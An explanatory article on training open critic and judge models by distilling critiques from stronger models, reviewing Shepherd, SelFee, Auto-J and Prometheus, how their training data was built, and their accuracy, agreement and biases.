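# Distilling critique ability from stronger models into open critic and judge models

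## What critic and judge models are, and how one learns from a stronger model

A critic model is a language model that assesses a piece of work in writing and names its flaws. A judge model gives a score or a preference, with or without a written critique. Developers use both to compare AI systems, pick the best of several drafts and supply rewards when training other models, jobs that would otherwise need a person to read every answer. Many of the strongest judges are general-purpose models from companies that sell access but don't release the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Since 2023, research groups have therefore trained smaller models with public weights on critiques and verdicts that a stronger model wrote. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

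Suppose an AI system is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. It answers that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that the train therefore arrives at 16:05. A good critic would write, "The conversion is right, but 15:40 plus 35 minutes is 16:15, not 16:05." A vague one would write, "The answer is clear and well organised but could be more accurate." Both might score the answer 2 out of 5, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell the critics apart.

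*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests for that difference. An evaluating model reads a judge's stated reasons and passes them only if they identify a specific, substantive fault in the worse answer or a real strength in the better one. Merely stating that one answer is more accurate or commenting on formatting fails. The test covers only correct verdicts, so it identifies judges that reach them without a good reason.

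Giving the train answer a 2 on its own is pointwise grading. In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question, such as this one and another that ends at 16:15, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two methods. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for 6 answers to 190 for 20. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

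A judge often receives a rubric or a reference answer along with the question and the answer to be judged. A rubric is a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. For the train problem, it might cover whether the arithmetic is right, with 5 for a correct result reached by correct steps and 2 for a sound method that ends in the wrong time. A reference answer is a model answer to compare against, here "16:15". Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, though it could solve at least one of the misjudged problems when given the question alone. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference answer cut them to 3.

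### Training on the teacher's text

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps for making a student judge: collecting the data, setting the prompt format, and fine-tuning an open model on the result. Each training example is a tuple of task, answer, critique and verdict, such as the train question, the answer "16:05", the good critique and the score 2. For *JudgeLM* (2023), Zhu, Wang and Wang drew 105,000 questions from public collections, took answers from 11 open models, paired the answers at random and had GPT-4 write scores and reasons for each pair. The verdict can also come from a source other than the teacher. *RM-R1* (2025) starts with pairs in which the better answer is already labeled and asks the teacher only to justify that label.

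Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts an existing model so that it reproduces the example outputs. Let $x$ be everything the student reads (the task, the answer or answers, any rubric and reference answer) and let $y$ be the critique followed by the verdict, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of $y$ over the data set $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

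Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the $t$-th token of the target text, given the input and the target tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's verdict "2" a probability of 0.25, that token adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual judges, uses the same loss divided by the number of examples.

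The loss falls as the student learns to match the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher had passed 16:05 as correct, the student would have learned to pass it too. The formula also gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter. In a tuple with a 60-token critique and a one-token score, the score is one of 61 terms, so a student can lower its loss a good deal by copying the teacher's phrasing before it gets any better at finding errors.

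A judge model usually writes its critique before its verdict. Language models write from left to right, so the score can draw on the critique only if the critique comes first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested this order on 80 questions, using their own majority vote as the standard. Asking for the explanation first raised GPT-4's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.5% and that of ChatGPT, a weaker OpenAI model, from 44.4% to 52.6%. Zhu and colleagues put the scores first for speed, so their judge can stop after writing two scores and add its reasons only on request.

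Newer evidence casts some doubt on the usual order of critique before verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from judges that were prompted but not fine-tuned. Across 16 combinations of trained model, judge and test, putting the verdict first gave the best average score in 12, and putting the critique first did so in three. The gains were clearest with the weaker judge, which had 3 billion parameters; with a stronger one, most differences were within the spread of repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then base its verdict on it. Students are often small models too, so they plausibly have the same problem, though training on good critiques could make wrong ones rarer.

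In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own critiques and verdicts instead of copying a teacher's text, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a simple reward of +1 when the judge selects the correct response and −1 otherwise.

### Why train an open judge

Cost was an early motive for training open judges. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of using GPT-4 to grade four model families at four sizes on 1,000 test items at over 2,000 dollars. The argument is weaker at more recent prices. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about 0.001 dollars per judgment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.015 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or roughly 100 and 1,500 dollars per 100,000 judgments. The saving still matters when a judge grades millions of outputs during training. Open judges can also be fast. The smallest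 model of Zhu and colleagues graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre graphics processors.

Privacy and stability have held up better as reasons to use an open judge. A hospital or a company can run one on its own machines without sending text to an outside provider. A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas a provider can update or retire a hosted model at any time. A research group that grades one system in March and another in October needs the same judge on both dates to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the systems or from the judge.

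### Accuracy, agreement and correlation

Accuracy against human preferences is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. With two options and no ties, guessing gives 50% accuracy. When someone can check or run the work, as with the train's arrival time, an outcome label can replace human opinion. Agreement with the teacher is the share of cases in which student and teacher reach the same verdict, right or wrong.

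A student's agreement with its teacher can differ from its accuracy. Suppose there are 100 pairs with a known better answer and no ties, the teacher gets 80 right, and the student agrees with the teacher on 90. On each of the other 10 pairs, one of them is right and the other is wrong. The student therefore gets between 70 and 90 pairs right, depending on how many of those 10 the teacher got right.

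| Where the 10 disagreements fall | Pairs the student gets right | Teacher's 20 errors that the student repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All where the teacher was right | 70 | 20 |
| 8 where it was right, 2 where it was wrong | 74 | 18 |
| 5 and 5 | 80 | 15 |
| All where the teacher was wrong | 90 | 10 |

A student that agrees with its teacher 90% of the time can be anywhere from ten points worse than the teacher to ten points better. If the student's disagreements are random, the second row shows the expected result. Even in the best case, the student repeats half of the teacher's errors.

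Zhu and colleagues report that their student model agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, and note that this exceeds 82%, the highest agreement among humans on MT-bench, a set of conversation questions. The comparison favors the student because the 90% measures how well it copies GPT-4 on a test built in the same way as its training data, while the 82% measures how often people share a preference.

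Judges can share errors even when none is known to have learned from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three companies, on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate that $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$ carry as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges, which here is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. The experiment does not identify the cause of the shared errors, but it sets a baseline for distillation, since a student that misses what its teacher misses may have learned to do so, or both may have found the same case hard.

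For pointwise scores, researchers mostly report the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores $s_i$ and a standard $h_i$, which may come from people or from the teacher:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. Suppose people score four answers as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A judge that scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets a perfect $r$ of 1 without matching a single score, while a judge that scores them 2, 2, 3 and 3 matches two but gets 0.89. A judge can therefore have a high correlation even if it is consistently too generous. When the standard is the teacher's scores, a high correlation shows that the judge agrees with the teacher, but doesn't establish that its scores are accurate.

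Human preferences are an unreliable standard. In the 80-question test of Wang and colleagues, the three annotators matched their own majority vote only 71.7% of the time on average. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and models compare the same answers in both orders. On complex tasks, people contradicted themselves on up to a third of the pairs. The best models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. A judge with 75% accuracy on such labels may therefore be much less than 25 percentage points below the attainable maximum.

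### Common biases

Judges also go wrong in regular ways, and four of these biases come up again and again:

- Position bias is favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt, most often the first.
- Length bias is favouring the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing.
- Polish bias is favouring fluent or neatly formatted text over correct text.
- Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above their quality.

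Researchers disagree about whether position bias still matters. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when they swapped the order of two similar answers. Soumik calls the bias negligible in five later models, but that test used pairs of identical answers, for which a judge can declare a tie. The 2023 judges also passed that test, yet failed when the answers were similar but not identical. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, finds a bias towards the first answer in all five languages and on every criterion it covers. Small open models, the usual starting point for a student, can be far worse. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs after a swap, against 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

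Bias toward longer or more polished answers varies by model. Soumik scored each bias as the share of verdicts for the kind of answer it favours minus the share against. On padded answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for brevity. Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points) had a larger effect. When the content was the same, four of the five judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76 in favour of formatting. This exceeds a sensible preference for readable text, since two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on a sample of the same pairs.

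Self-preference is harder to establish, because a model's own answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but judged that they had too little data to tell whether this was bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats self-preference as particularly worrying because it can directly undermine a comparison between models. A distilled judge may have a closely related bias, teacher preference bias, in which it overrates its teacher's answers.

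The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's judgments, so any bias in them becomes part of the training data. Position bias is the easiest to counter there. Zhu and colleagues added copies of examples with the two answers swapped, along with their GPT-4 scores, so that position alone no longer predicted the winner. Biases related to length and polish are harder to counter because changing either one means rewriting the answer.

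## Shepherd, SelFee and Auto-J: three sources of training critiques

In 2023, three research groups released open critics trained on critiques from very different sources. Shepherd's critiques came from forum users and hired experts, SelFee's from ChatGPT, and Auto-J's from GPT-4, though Auto-J's developers kept a GPT-4 comparison only if its verdict matched a human one. The results are now out of date, because all three critics were built on early Llama models (Meta's open-weight family) and current models far surpass both the critics and their teachers, but anyone who trains a critic today still has to choose among the same sources.

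| Critic | Parameters | Who wrote the critiques | Training examples | Check on the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | 7 billion | Forum users and hired experts | About 8,000 | Votes, edits and keywords for forum text, review for expert text |
| SelFee | 7 or 13 billion | ChatGPT | 178,000 | None afterwards, though ChatGPT saw the true answer for about 40% |
| Auto-J | 13 billion | GPT-4 | 4,396 | Human labels for 3,436 comparisons, none for 960 single-answer critiques |

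### Shepherd: critiques written by people

No stronger model wrote Shepherd's training critiques, though lists of distilled critics often include it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) took most of the critiques from Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer communities, and from 16 Reddit forums such as AskHistorians and AskCulinary. They treated a post as the question, a top-level comment as an answer, and a reply to that comment as a possible critique.

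Many forum replies are jokes or follow-up questions, but Wang and colleagues wanted replies that either improved a mostly correct answer or pointed out what was wrong with a bad one. They searched for words such as "agree" and "indeed" to find the first kind, and "incorrect" and "disagree" to find the second. They also collected replies that came before an edit to the answer. An edit is decent evidence that the critic was right, since the person who made it had the most reason to defend the original, though people also edit for unrelated reasons.

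A reply can have the right form and still be mistaken, so the team added a filter based on score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. A reply that called an answer wrong had to score above 2 and higher than the answer. A reply with 9 points would therefore stay in the data if the answer had 4 points but be removed if the answer had 40, even if the reply was right. For replies to mostly correct answers, the filter required a score of about 10 for the answer and 2 for the reply. The filter removes many bad critiques, but it also removes experts' corrections of popular mistakes when they don't get enough votes.

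The remaining text was informal. For example, one Stack Overflow critique about a feature missing from Internet Explorer begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends with a request for someone to kill the browser.

The other 1,317 examples came from experts at a translation and annotation firm, which quoted 8 dollars per example. Each expert saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and described the candidate's errors. About a third of the questions were school maths problems. In one example, a recipe for home-made clay listed "baking power". The expert explained that the writer probably meant baking powder, but that the recipe needed baking soda. Open models wrote many of the flawed answers in Shepherd's input, but people wrote the critiques.

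Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 only after training. They saved a copy of the model every 50 steps over 3,000 steps, read the copies' critiques of 20 held-out examples and picked the best three. GPT-4 then chose one of the three. That choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which is too little to teach a model anything about critique.

### SelFee: critiques written by ChatGPT

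*SelFee* is plain distillation on a much larger scale. Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023) gathered instructions from five sources, including shared ChatGPT conversations and collections of maths and coding problems. ChatGPT answered each instruction, wrote feedback on its answer and decided whether the answer needed revision. If it did, ChatGPT revised it and repeated the process. The student learned to produce the whole chain of answer, feedback and revised answer from the instruction alone.

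ChatGPT saw the true answer while it wrote feedback for the maths, coding and standard language tasks, which make up about 40% of the data. This should have made the feedback more accurate, but the student model learns to imitate that feedback without seeing the answer. It could therefore learn to report errors that it has no way of finding. Human-written critiques can cause the same problem, since Shepherd's experts also saw the correct answer.

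Ye and colleagues tested the quality of SelFee's answers. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 questions and scored them relative to ChatGPT's. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 101.4 when it had to revise at least three times, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 98.2 with no minimum number of revisions. Ye and colleagues asked readers to treat these results with caution, and reported that SelFee lagged behind ChatGPT in maths, reasoning, factual knowledge and code. A critic needs those skills most, so the near tie with ChatGPT on 80 mixed questions is little evidence that SelFee could find errors as well as its teacher.

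### The comparison between Shepherd and SelFee

Wang and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Shepherd and SelFee on 352 answers. Of these, 300 came from six public test sets and 52 from CritiqueEval, which the team built from Reddit questions posted between June 2022 and June 2023, after the training data ended. GPT-4 and human raters picked the better of two critiques or called neither significantly better. Shepherd's win rate against SelFee was 53.0% with GPT-4 as judge and 59.7% with human raters. Against ChatGPT, it was 56.0% with GPT-4 and 49.6% with human raters.

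SelFee had an unfair advantage on part of the test because its training data contained 41 of the 352 questions, including 33 of the 50 from AlpacaFarm, one of the public sets. Shepherd still won, and leaving out AlpacaFarm raises its win rate with human raters only slightly, to about 60%.

CritiqueEval's questions were not in the training data of ChatGPT or the Llama models, but they came from the same website as much of Shepherd's training data, so the test is close to in-domain for Shepherd. Human raters gave Shepherd a 66.3% win rate over ChatGPT on CritiqueEval, compared with an average of 46.7% on the six public sets. Shepherd's overall tie with ChatGPT therefore depends partly on a test that suited it.

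The test also required SelFee to review someone else's text, although Ye and colleagues had trained it to answer questions and criticise its own drafts. Wang and colleagues found that it often gave vague feedback or answered the question itself, which is unsurprising given that training. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether ChatGPT's critiques were worse training data than people's.

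Pointwise scores from 1 to 7 gave a different ranking. A score of 4 or higher means that the critic correctly judged whether the answer was right, and a 7 means that it also clearly identified the main errors and gave useful advice. Alpaca, another fine-tuned Llama model, was not specially trained to write critiques.

| Critic | GPT-4's average score | Human raters' average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
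| Alpaca 7B | 4.69 | 2.82 | 1.87 |
| SelFee 7B | 5.49 | 3.60 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.31 | 1.94 |
| Shepherd 7B | 5.37 | 4.55 | 0.82 |

The human column shows the average of the scores on the seven test sets, because the overall figures that Wang and colleagues report cannot be right. They list ChatGPT's overall score as 4.59, but its highest score on any set is 4.56.

GPT-4 scored SelFee higher than Shepherd, while people scored Shepherd almost a full point higher than SelFee. GPT-4 gave every critic higher scores than people did, by about 1.9 points for three of them but only 0.8 for Shepherd. Those three are an OpenAI model and two student models trained on text from OpenAI models. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4 favoring prose that resembles its own, though the experiment wasn't designed to test for that. Wang and colleagues offer a narrower explanation, that GPT-4 rewarded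 SelFee for often suggesting small general additions, such as more examples, even when an answer already had plenty. They recommend using GPT-4 for pairwise comparison instead.

GPT-4 also misgraded critiques when it lacked the knowledge to spot an error. In one case, only Shepherd found the mistake in an answer, but GPT-4 gave Shepherd's critique a low score and gave high scores to the critics that missed the mistake.

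Shepherd had weaknesses that its average score doesn't show. Human raters gave it more 7s than they gave ChatGPT, but also more 2s, the score for misjudging whether an answer is right. Even when its verdict was correct, its reasoning could be wrong. One test answer claimed that some frogs eat fruit, vegetables and nectar, while the reference answer mentioned only insects. ChatGPT praised the answer. SelFee called it accurate and gave it 8 out of 10, then wrote that it needed revision. Shepherd rejected it, but then repeated the error by stating that some frogs eat mainly plants, fruits and vegetables.

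### Building Auto-J's training data

*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Auto-J, a model designed to both compare two answers and criticise a single answer. Other groups later ran Auto-J on their own tests and reused its data to measure bias.

Auto-J's developers first defined 58 scenarios for requests, such as planning, code generation and writing an email, and wrote 332 criteria by hand. A plan, for instance, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough, and meet general standards such as accuracy and good grammar. A separate model assigned each request to a scenario. It was right on 72.6% of test requests, so GPT-4 probably judged a fair number of training examples by criteria meant for another kind of task.

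For the pairwise data, Li and colleagues took pairs of answers from six public collections in which people had marked the better answer or a tie. About four fifths of the final examples came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two models. GPT-4 read the request, both answers and the scenario's criteria, listed the factors that distinguished the answers and gave a verdict. For exam-type questions, it first worked out its own answer, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023). Li and colleagues discarded every judgment that contradicted the human label or that they couldn't convert to a standard format. They kept at most 100 examples per scenario, for a total of 3,436.

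Each of the 960 single-answer examples took three calls to GPT-4. Li and colleagues collected one critique written with the criteria and one written without them, then had GPT-4 merge the two and add a score from 1 to 10. They combined them because GPT-4 followed the criteria too rigidly when it was given them, while the critiques it wrote without them were shorter but included details the criteria didn't cover.

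In one example, the user asked for a five-day trip to France, but the answer planned only four days and put a long journey from Paris to the Riviera on the fourth. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The one written without criteria also questioned the journey to the Riviera, while the one written with criteria recommended adding a timetable, a budget and more creative suggestions. The merged critique included all of these points and gave the plan a 5. It is thorough, but it lists the missing day, a plain failure to do what the user asked, among many complaints that would apply to almost any travel plan.

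Nobody checked these 960 critiques against human labels. GPT-4 was told to describe only shortcomings, and it scored just 34 of the 960 answers at 7 or above. Auto-J's scores are similarly bunched. When it later graded 53 open models on a public set of instructions, every model's average fell between 4.3 and 5.7.

Early versions of Auto-J that had the criteria in their input performed poorly and often just paraphrased them. Li and colleagues therefore removed the criteria from the input but left GPT-4's judgments unchanged, so Auto-J had to learn from examples which qualities matter for which request. This made Auto-J easy to use, since nobody has to supply criteria, but it also meant the model was not trained to follow criteria that a user writes.

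Li and colleagues then added copies of the pairwise examples with the two answers swapped, as Zhu and colleagues did for JudgeLM. They also duplicated the single-answer examples to keep the two kinds of data in balance. They trained the student, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, on the combined set for five passes.

### Agreement with human labels

The main test had 1,392 pairs with human labels, 24 for each scenario. People called 373 of them ties. A judge saw each pair twice, in both orders, and got credit only if its two verdicts matched each other and the human label. A judge that picked at random among first, second and tie would pass one time in nine, so Auto-J's 55.0% is much further above chance than it would be on a test where guessing scores 50%.

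| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with human label | Agreement among pairs with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.9% | 62.3% | 72.5% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 83.4% | 55.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 69.9% | 46.1% | 66.0% |
| ChatGPT | 62.4% | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 48.6% | 29.8% | 61.3% |

Auto-J scored 25 points higher than Llama 2 Chat 13B, the model it started from, and closed about three quarters of that model's gap to GPT-4. The last column divides the third by the second to show how often a judge's consistent verdicts matched people's. ChatGPT did slightly better than Auto-J on this measure, so Auto-J's 12-point lead in overall agreement comes from giving the same verdict in both orders more often. The measure somewhat favours inconsistent judges, because the pairs they judge consistently are probably easier. Still, training on swapped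 copies is easy and needs no teacher, and it plausibly accounts for much of the improvement.

The gap between Auto-J and GPT-4 varied by subject. The two were about level on general conversation. On exam questions, Auto-J agreed with people on 38.9% of pairs and GPT-4 on 51.4%, though that is a difference of only nine pairs out of 72.

GPT-4's explanations did not measurably improve the verdicts. Li and colleagues trained one version of the student on the verdicts alone, and it reached 55.0%. They also trained a standard reward model, which scores each answer but writes no text, on the same pairs, and it reached 54.5%. Several existing reward models came close. The best of them scored 54.3% on GAIR-NLP's leaderboard, after a search for the score difference that should count as a tie. Someone who needs only a verdict could therefore have done without the distilled critiques.

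### Critiques compared with the teacher's

Li and colleagues tested critique quality separately. They had Auto-J and other models critique the same 232 answers, then asked GPT-4 and four graduate students which critique was better. GPT-4 chose Auto-J's critique over SelFee's in 94% of comparisons, and the students did so in 78%. Auto-J won 74% of comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged and 50% when the students did, though the students called most of the rest ties. Li and colleagues suggest that Auto-J's clear structure led GPT-4 to favour its critiques, while the students paid more attention to content.

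Auto-J even came out ahead of its own teacher. GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critique to its own in 126 cases and its own in 104. The human raters were also on the student's side overall, but not in every field:

| Type of request | Auto-J better | Tie | GPT-4 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| General communication | 35 | 3 | 10 |
| Functional writing | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| Rewriting | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Summarisation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
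| Creative writing | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| Code | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Exam questions | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Language tasks (translation, extraction and others) | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| All | 107 | 41 | 84 |

Auto-J's overall lead over GPT-4, 107 to 84, is modest. If the raters had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The lead comes from general communication and functional writing, where an answer could usually have included more. GPT-4 won on exam questions, code and language tasks, where a critic often has to work out whether the answer is right.

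Auto-J could beat its teacher, GPT-4, in this test because it learned from critiques that GPT-4 had written with better instructions and a longer procedure. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote two critiques, one of them with hand-written criteria, and merged them. In the test, it wrote each critique in one call with a short prompt.

Auto-J's thorough critiques could also be overly critical. In a case that Li and colleagues present as a success, the answer gave instructions to grill salmon for 5–7 minutes on the first side and 3–4 on the other, until the fish flakes easily with a fork. Auto-J's critique listed a lack of specific cooking times as a flaw, then quoted those times as too vague. It also faulted the answer for not giving a detailed way to tell when the fish is done, and the answer received a score of 5 out of 10.

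### Choosing among many answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a request, a judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues did this for 116 requests with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, and had GPT-4 grade the chosen answers from 1 to 10. With 32 answers to choose from, Auto-J's picks averaged 8.34 for Llama 2 Chat and 7.97 for Vicuna, compared with 8.14 and 7.32 for ChatGPT's picks. The reward model trained on Auto-J's pairs did about as well as Auto-J, with 8.42 and 7.94.

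The problem is that GPT-4 had also supplied training text for Auto-J. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that a test becomes circular when the judge that supplies a training reward, or a close relative of that judge, also does the final evaluation. The objection applies here too, although GPT-4 supplied text rather than a reward. If GPT-4 overrates some kind of answer and Auto-J has learned to do the same, Auto-J will choose such answers and GPT-4 will grade them highly.

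Auto-J's scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.39 for the reward model. Yet GPT-4 gave about the same grades to the answers that the two selected. Auto-J was trained on 960 of GPT-4's scores and the reward model on none, so Auto-J's higher correlation may reflect training on how GPT-4 assigns scores more than a better ability to judge quality.

Auto-J's average scores for the 53 open models had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-4's results. Averaging over many answers largely cancels random errors, but any preference that Auto-J shares with GPT-4 remains and raises the correlation. The result therefore supports using Auto-J only as a cheap substitute for GPT-4 in ranking models.

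### What the human-label filter removes and leaves in

Each of Auto-J's pairwise training examples combines a human verdict with an explanation written by GPT-4. Filtering removed the examples where GPT-4's verdict differed from the human one. Auto-J therefore learned less exclusively from its teacher than SelFee did, at least in choosing between two answers.

The filter improves the labels because two judges who err separately seldom agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that each pair has a truly better answer, that people pick it with probability $h$ and GPT-4 with probability $t$, and that their errors are independent. The share of correct verdicts among the pairs that survive is

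$$\frac{ht}{ht+(1-h)(1-t)}$$

If people and GPT-4 are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 68% of the pairs, and about 94% of those verdicts are correct. Keeping only these pairs helps less if the two make the same mistakes, for instance because both favor long answers, since the shared errors remain. If half of GPT-4's errors are also human errors, people and GPT-4 agree on 80% of the pairs, and 87.5% of those verdicts are correct.

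The filter doesn't check the explanation. Li and colleagues print a training example that passed it, in which a user wants a PowerShell script to run without waiting for input. GPT-4 chose the same answer as people had and gave six reasons, most of which repeat that the answer correctly uses the flag "-NoInteractive". PowerShell has no such flag; the real one is "-NonInteractive". The false statement went into the training data because GPT-4's verdict matched the human one.

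Auto-J sometimes reasons in the same way. In one test case, it compared two emails telling a family about flights booked for Thanksgiving and picked the one people preferred. One reason it gave was that this email included the arrival and departure dates, but both emails did.

In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on Auto-J, measured how common such errors are. They had GPT-4 split critiques into single statements and check whether each was factual, which it did correctly nearly 90% of the time. They also measured how much each critique covered of a reference critique written by GPT-4.

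| Who wrote the critique | Factual statements | Coverage of GPT-4's critique |
|---|---|---|
| People (from Shepherd's expert data) | 83.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 64.3% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 76.4% | 70.7% |
| SelFee (13B) | 69.6% | 51.1% |

By this count, almost a quarter of Auto-J's statements were false, although some of those are probably mistakes by the grader. The human critiques were the most accurate but covered less, and they were short, averaging 3.3 statements against 8.1 for critiques by a mix of language models. The coverage measure also favours Auto-J, since a model trained on GPT-4's output is likely to raise the points GPT-4 would raise. Auto-J's figures are for critiques of single answers, a task for which its training data was never filtered using human labels, so they can't show how much a verdict filter helps. They do show that Auto-J made a fair number of false statements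 even though its agreement on verdicts was good.

Researchers have since tried to check the reasons directly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons match people's. The share of matching reasons rose from 25% to 37%, so most still did not match. *Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes sampling several judgments that reach the same correct verdict and training the judge to prefer those with better-supported arguments. A filter like Auto-J's does not distinguish between these judgments.

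The filter also discards contested cases. Ties make up 26.8% of Auto-J's test pairs but only 7.2% of its training pairs. If the original data had the same share of ties as the test set, a pair that people called a tie was only about a fifth as likely to survive the filter as one with a winner. This is probably because GPT-4 rarely declares a tie, so it contradicted the human label on most tied pairs. Auto-J therefore had few examples for learning when to declare a tie, and a judge that never declares one can agree with people on at most 73.2% of the test pairs.

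Close comparisons in which people picked a winner must also have dropped out more often than easy ones, since people and GPT-4 disagree most when two answers are nearly equal or the better one is hard to recognise. Some of the lost labels were noise, which the student is better off without, but in other cases people saw something that GPT-4 missed, and the student could have learned from those to do better than its teacher. *RM-R1* keeps such cases in the data by giving the teacher the human label and asking it to justify that label, but the teacher may then have to invent reasons for a verdict it would not have reached.

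## Prometheus: learning to grade by written rubrics

Auto-J's developers collected existing answers and kept GPT-4's verdict on a pair only when it matched the human verdict. For Prometheus, a judge released in 2023, Kim and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a score first, then had it write an answer that should earn that score and feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 training examples without human labels. Each example also included a rubric, so Prometheus could learn to grade by any criterion a user writes, which Auto-J's training did not cover.

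### The Feedback Collection

The training set, called the Feedback Collection, began with 50 rubrics that the researchers wrote, each with scores from 1 to 5. They prompted GPT-4 with four randomly chosen rubrics at a time to generate a new one. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics, so that the student model would be trained on similar criteria in different words. After ten rounds, there were 1,000 rubrics.

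GPT-4 then wrote 20 tasks for each rubric, 20,000 in all. The rubrics had to come first because many suit only certain tasks. Whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, for instance, is irrelevant to a maths problem. GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer for each task that should earn a 5.

In the last step, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to each task, one for each score, together with feedback. Its prompt contained the rubric, the reference answer and the target score, along with instructions to match the reference answer's number of sentences and end the feedback with the score. Answers at every score were about equally long, so the student model couldn't judge quality by length. Each score had exactly 20,000 examples, so the training data didn't favor any score.

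An invented example shows what goes into a training item:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Does the answer warn about the risks that matter in the user's situation? |
| Description of a 3 | Names a relevant risk but gives incomplete advice on avoiding it |
| Description of a 5 | Names every serious risk and explains how to avoid it |
| Task | "I'm stripping the old paint in my 1930s kitchen this weekend, and we have a baby. How should I do it?" |
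| Reference answer | Test the paint for lead, never sand it dry, seal off the room, and keep the baby away until you have cleaned up |
| Answer, written to earn a 3 | Old paint can contain lead, so put on a mask, sand the walls and vacuum up the dust |
| Feedback | The answer mentions lead but recommends dry sanding, which spreads it, and ignores the baby. So the overall score is 3. |

Kim and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat to write each item's feedback and score, given the rest of the item. The judge performed worse when it was also trained to reproduce its input.

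### Labels made by specification

In the example, GPT-4 was given a target score of 3 before the answer existed. Nobody graded the finished answer to check whether it deserved a 3, and the feedback explains a score that had already been chosen.

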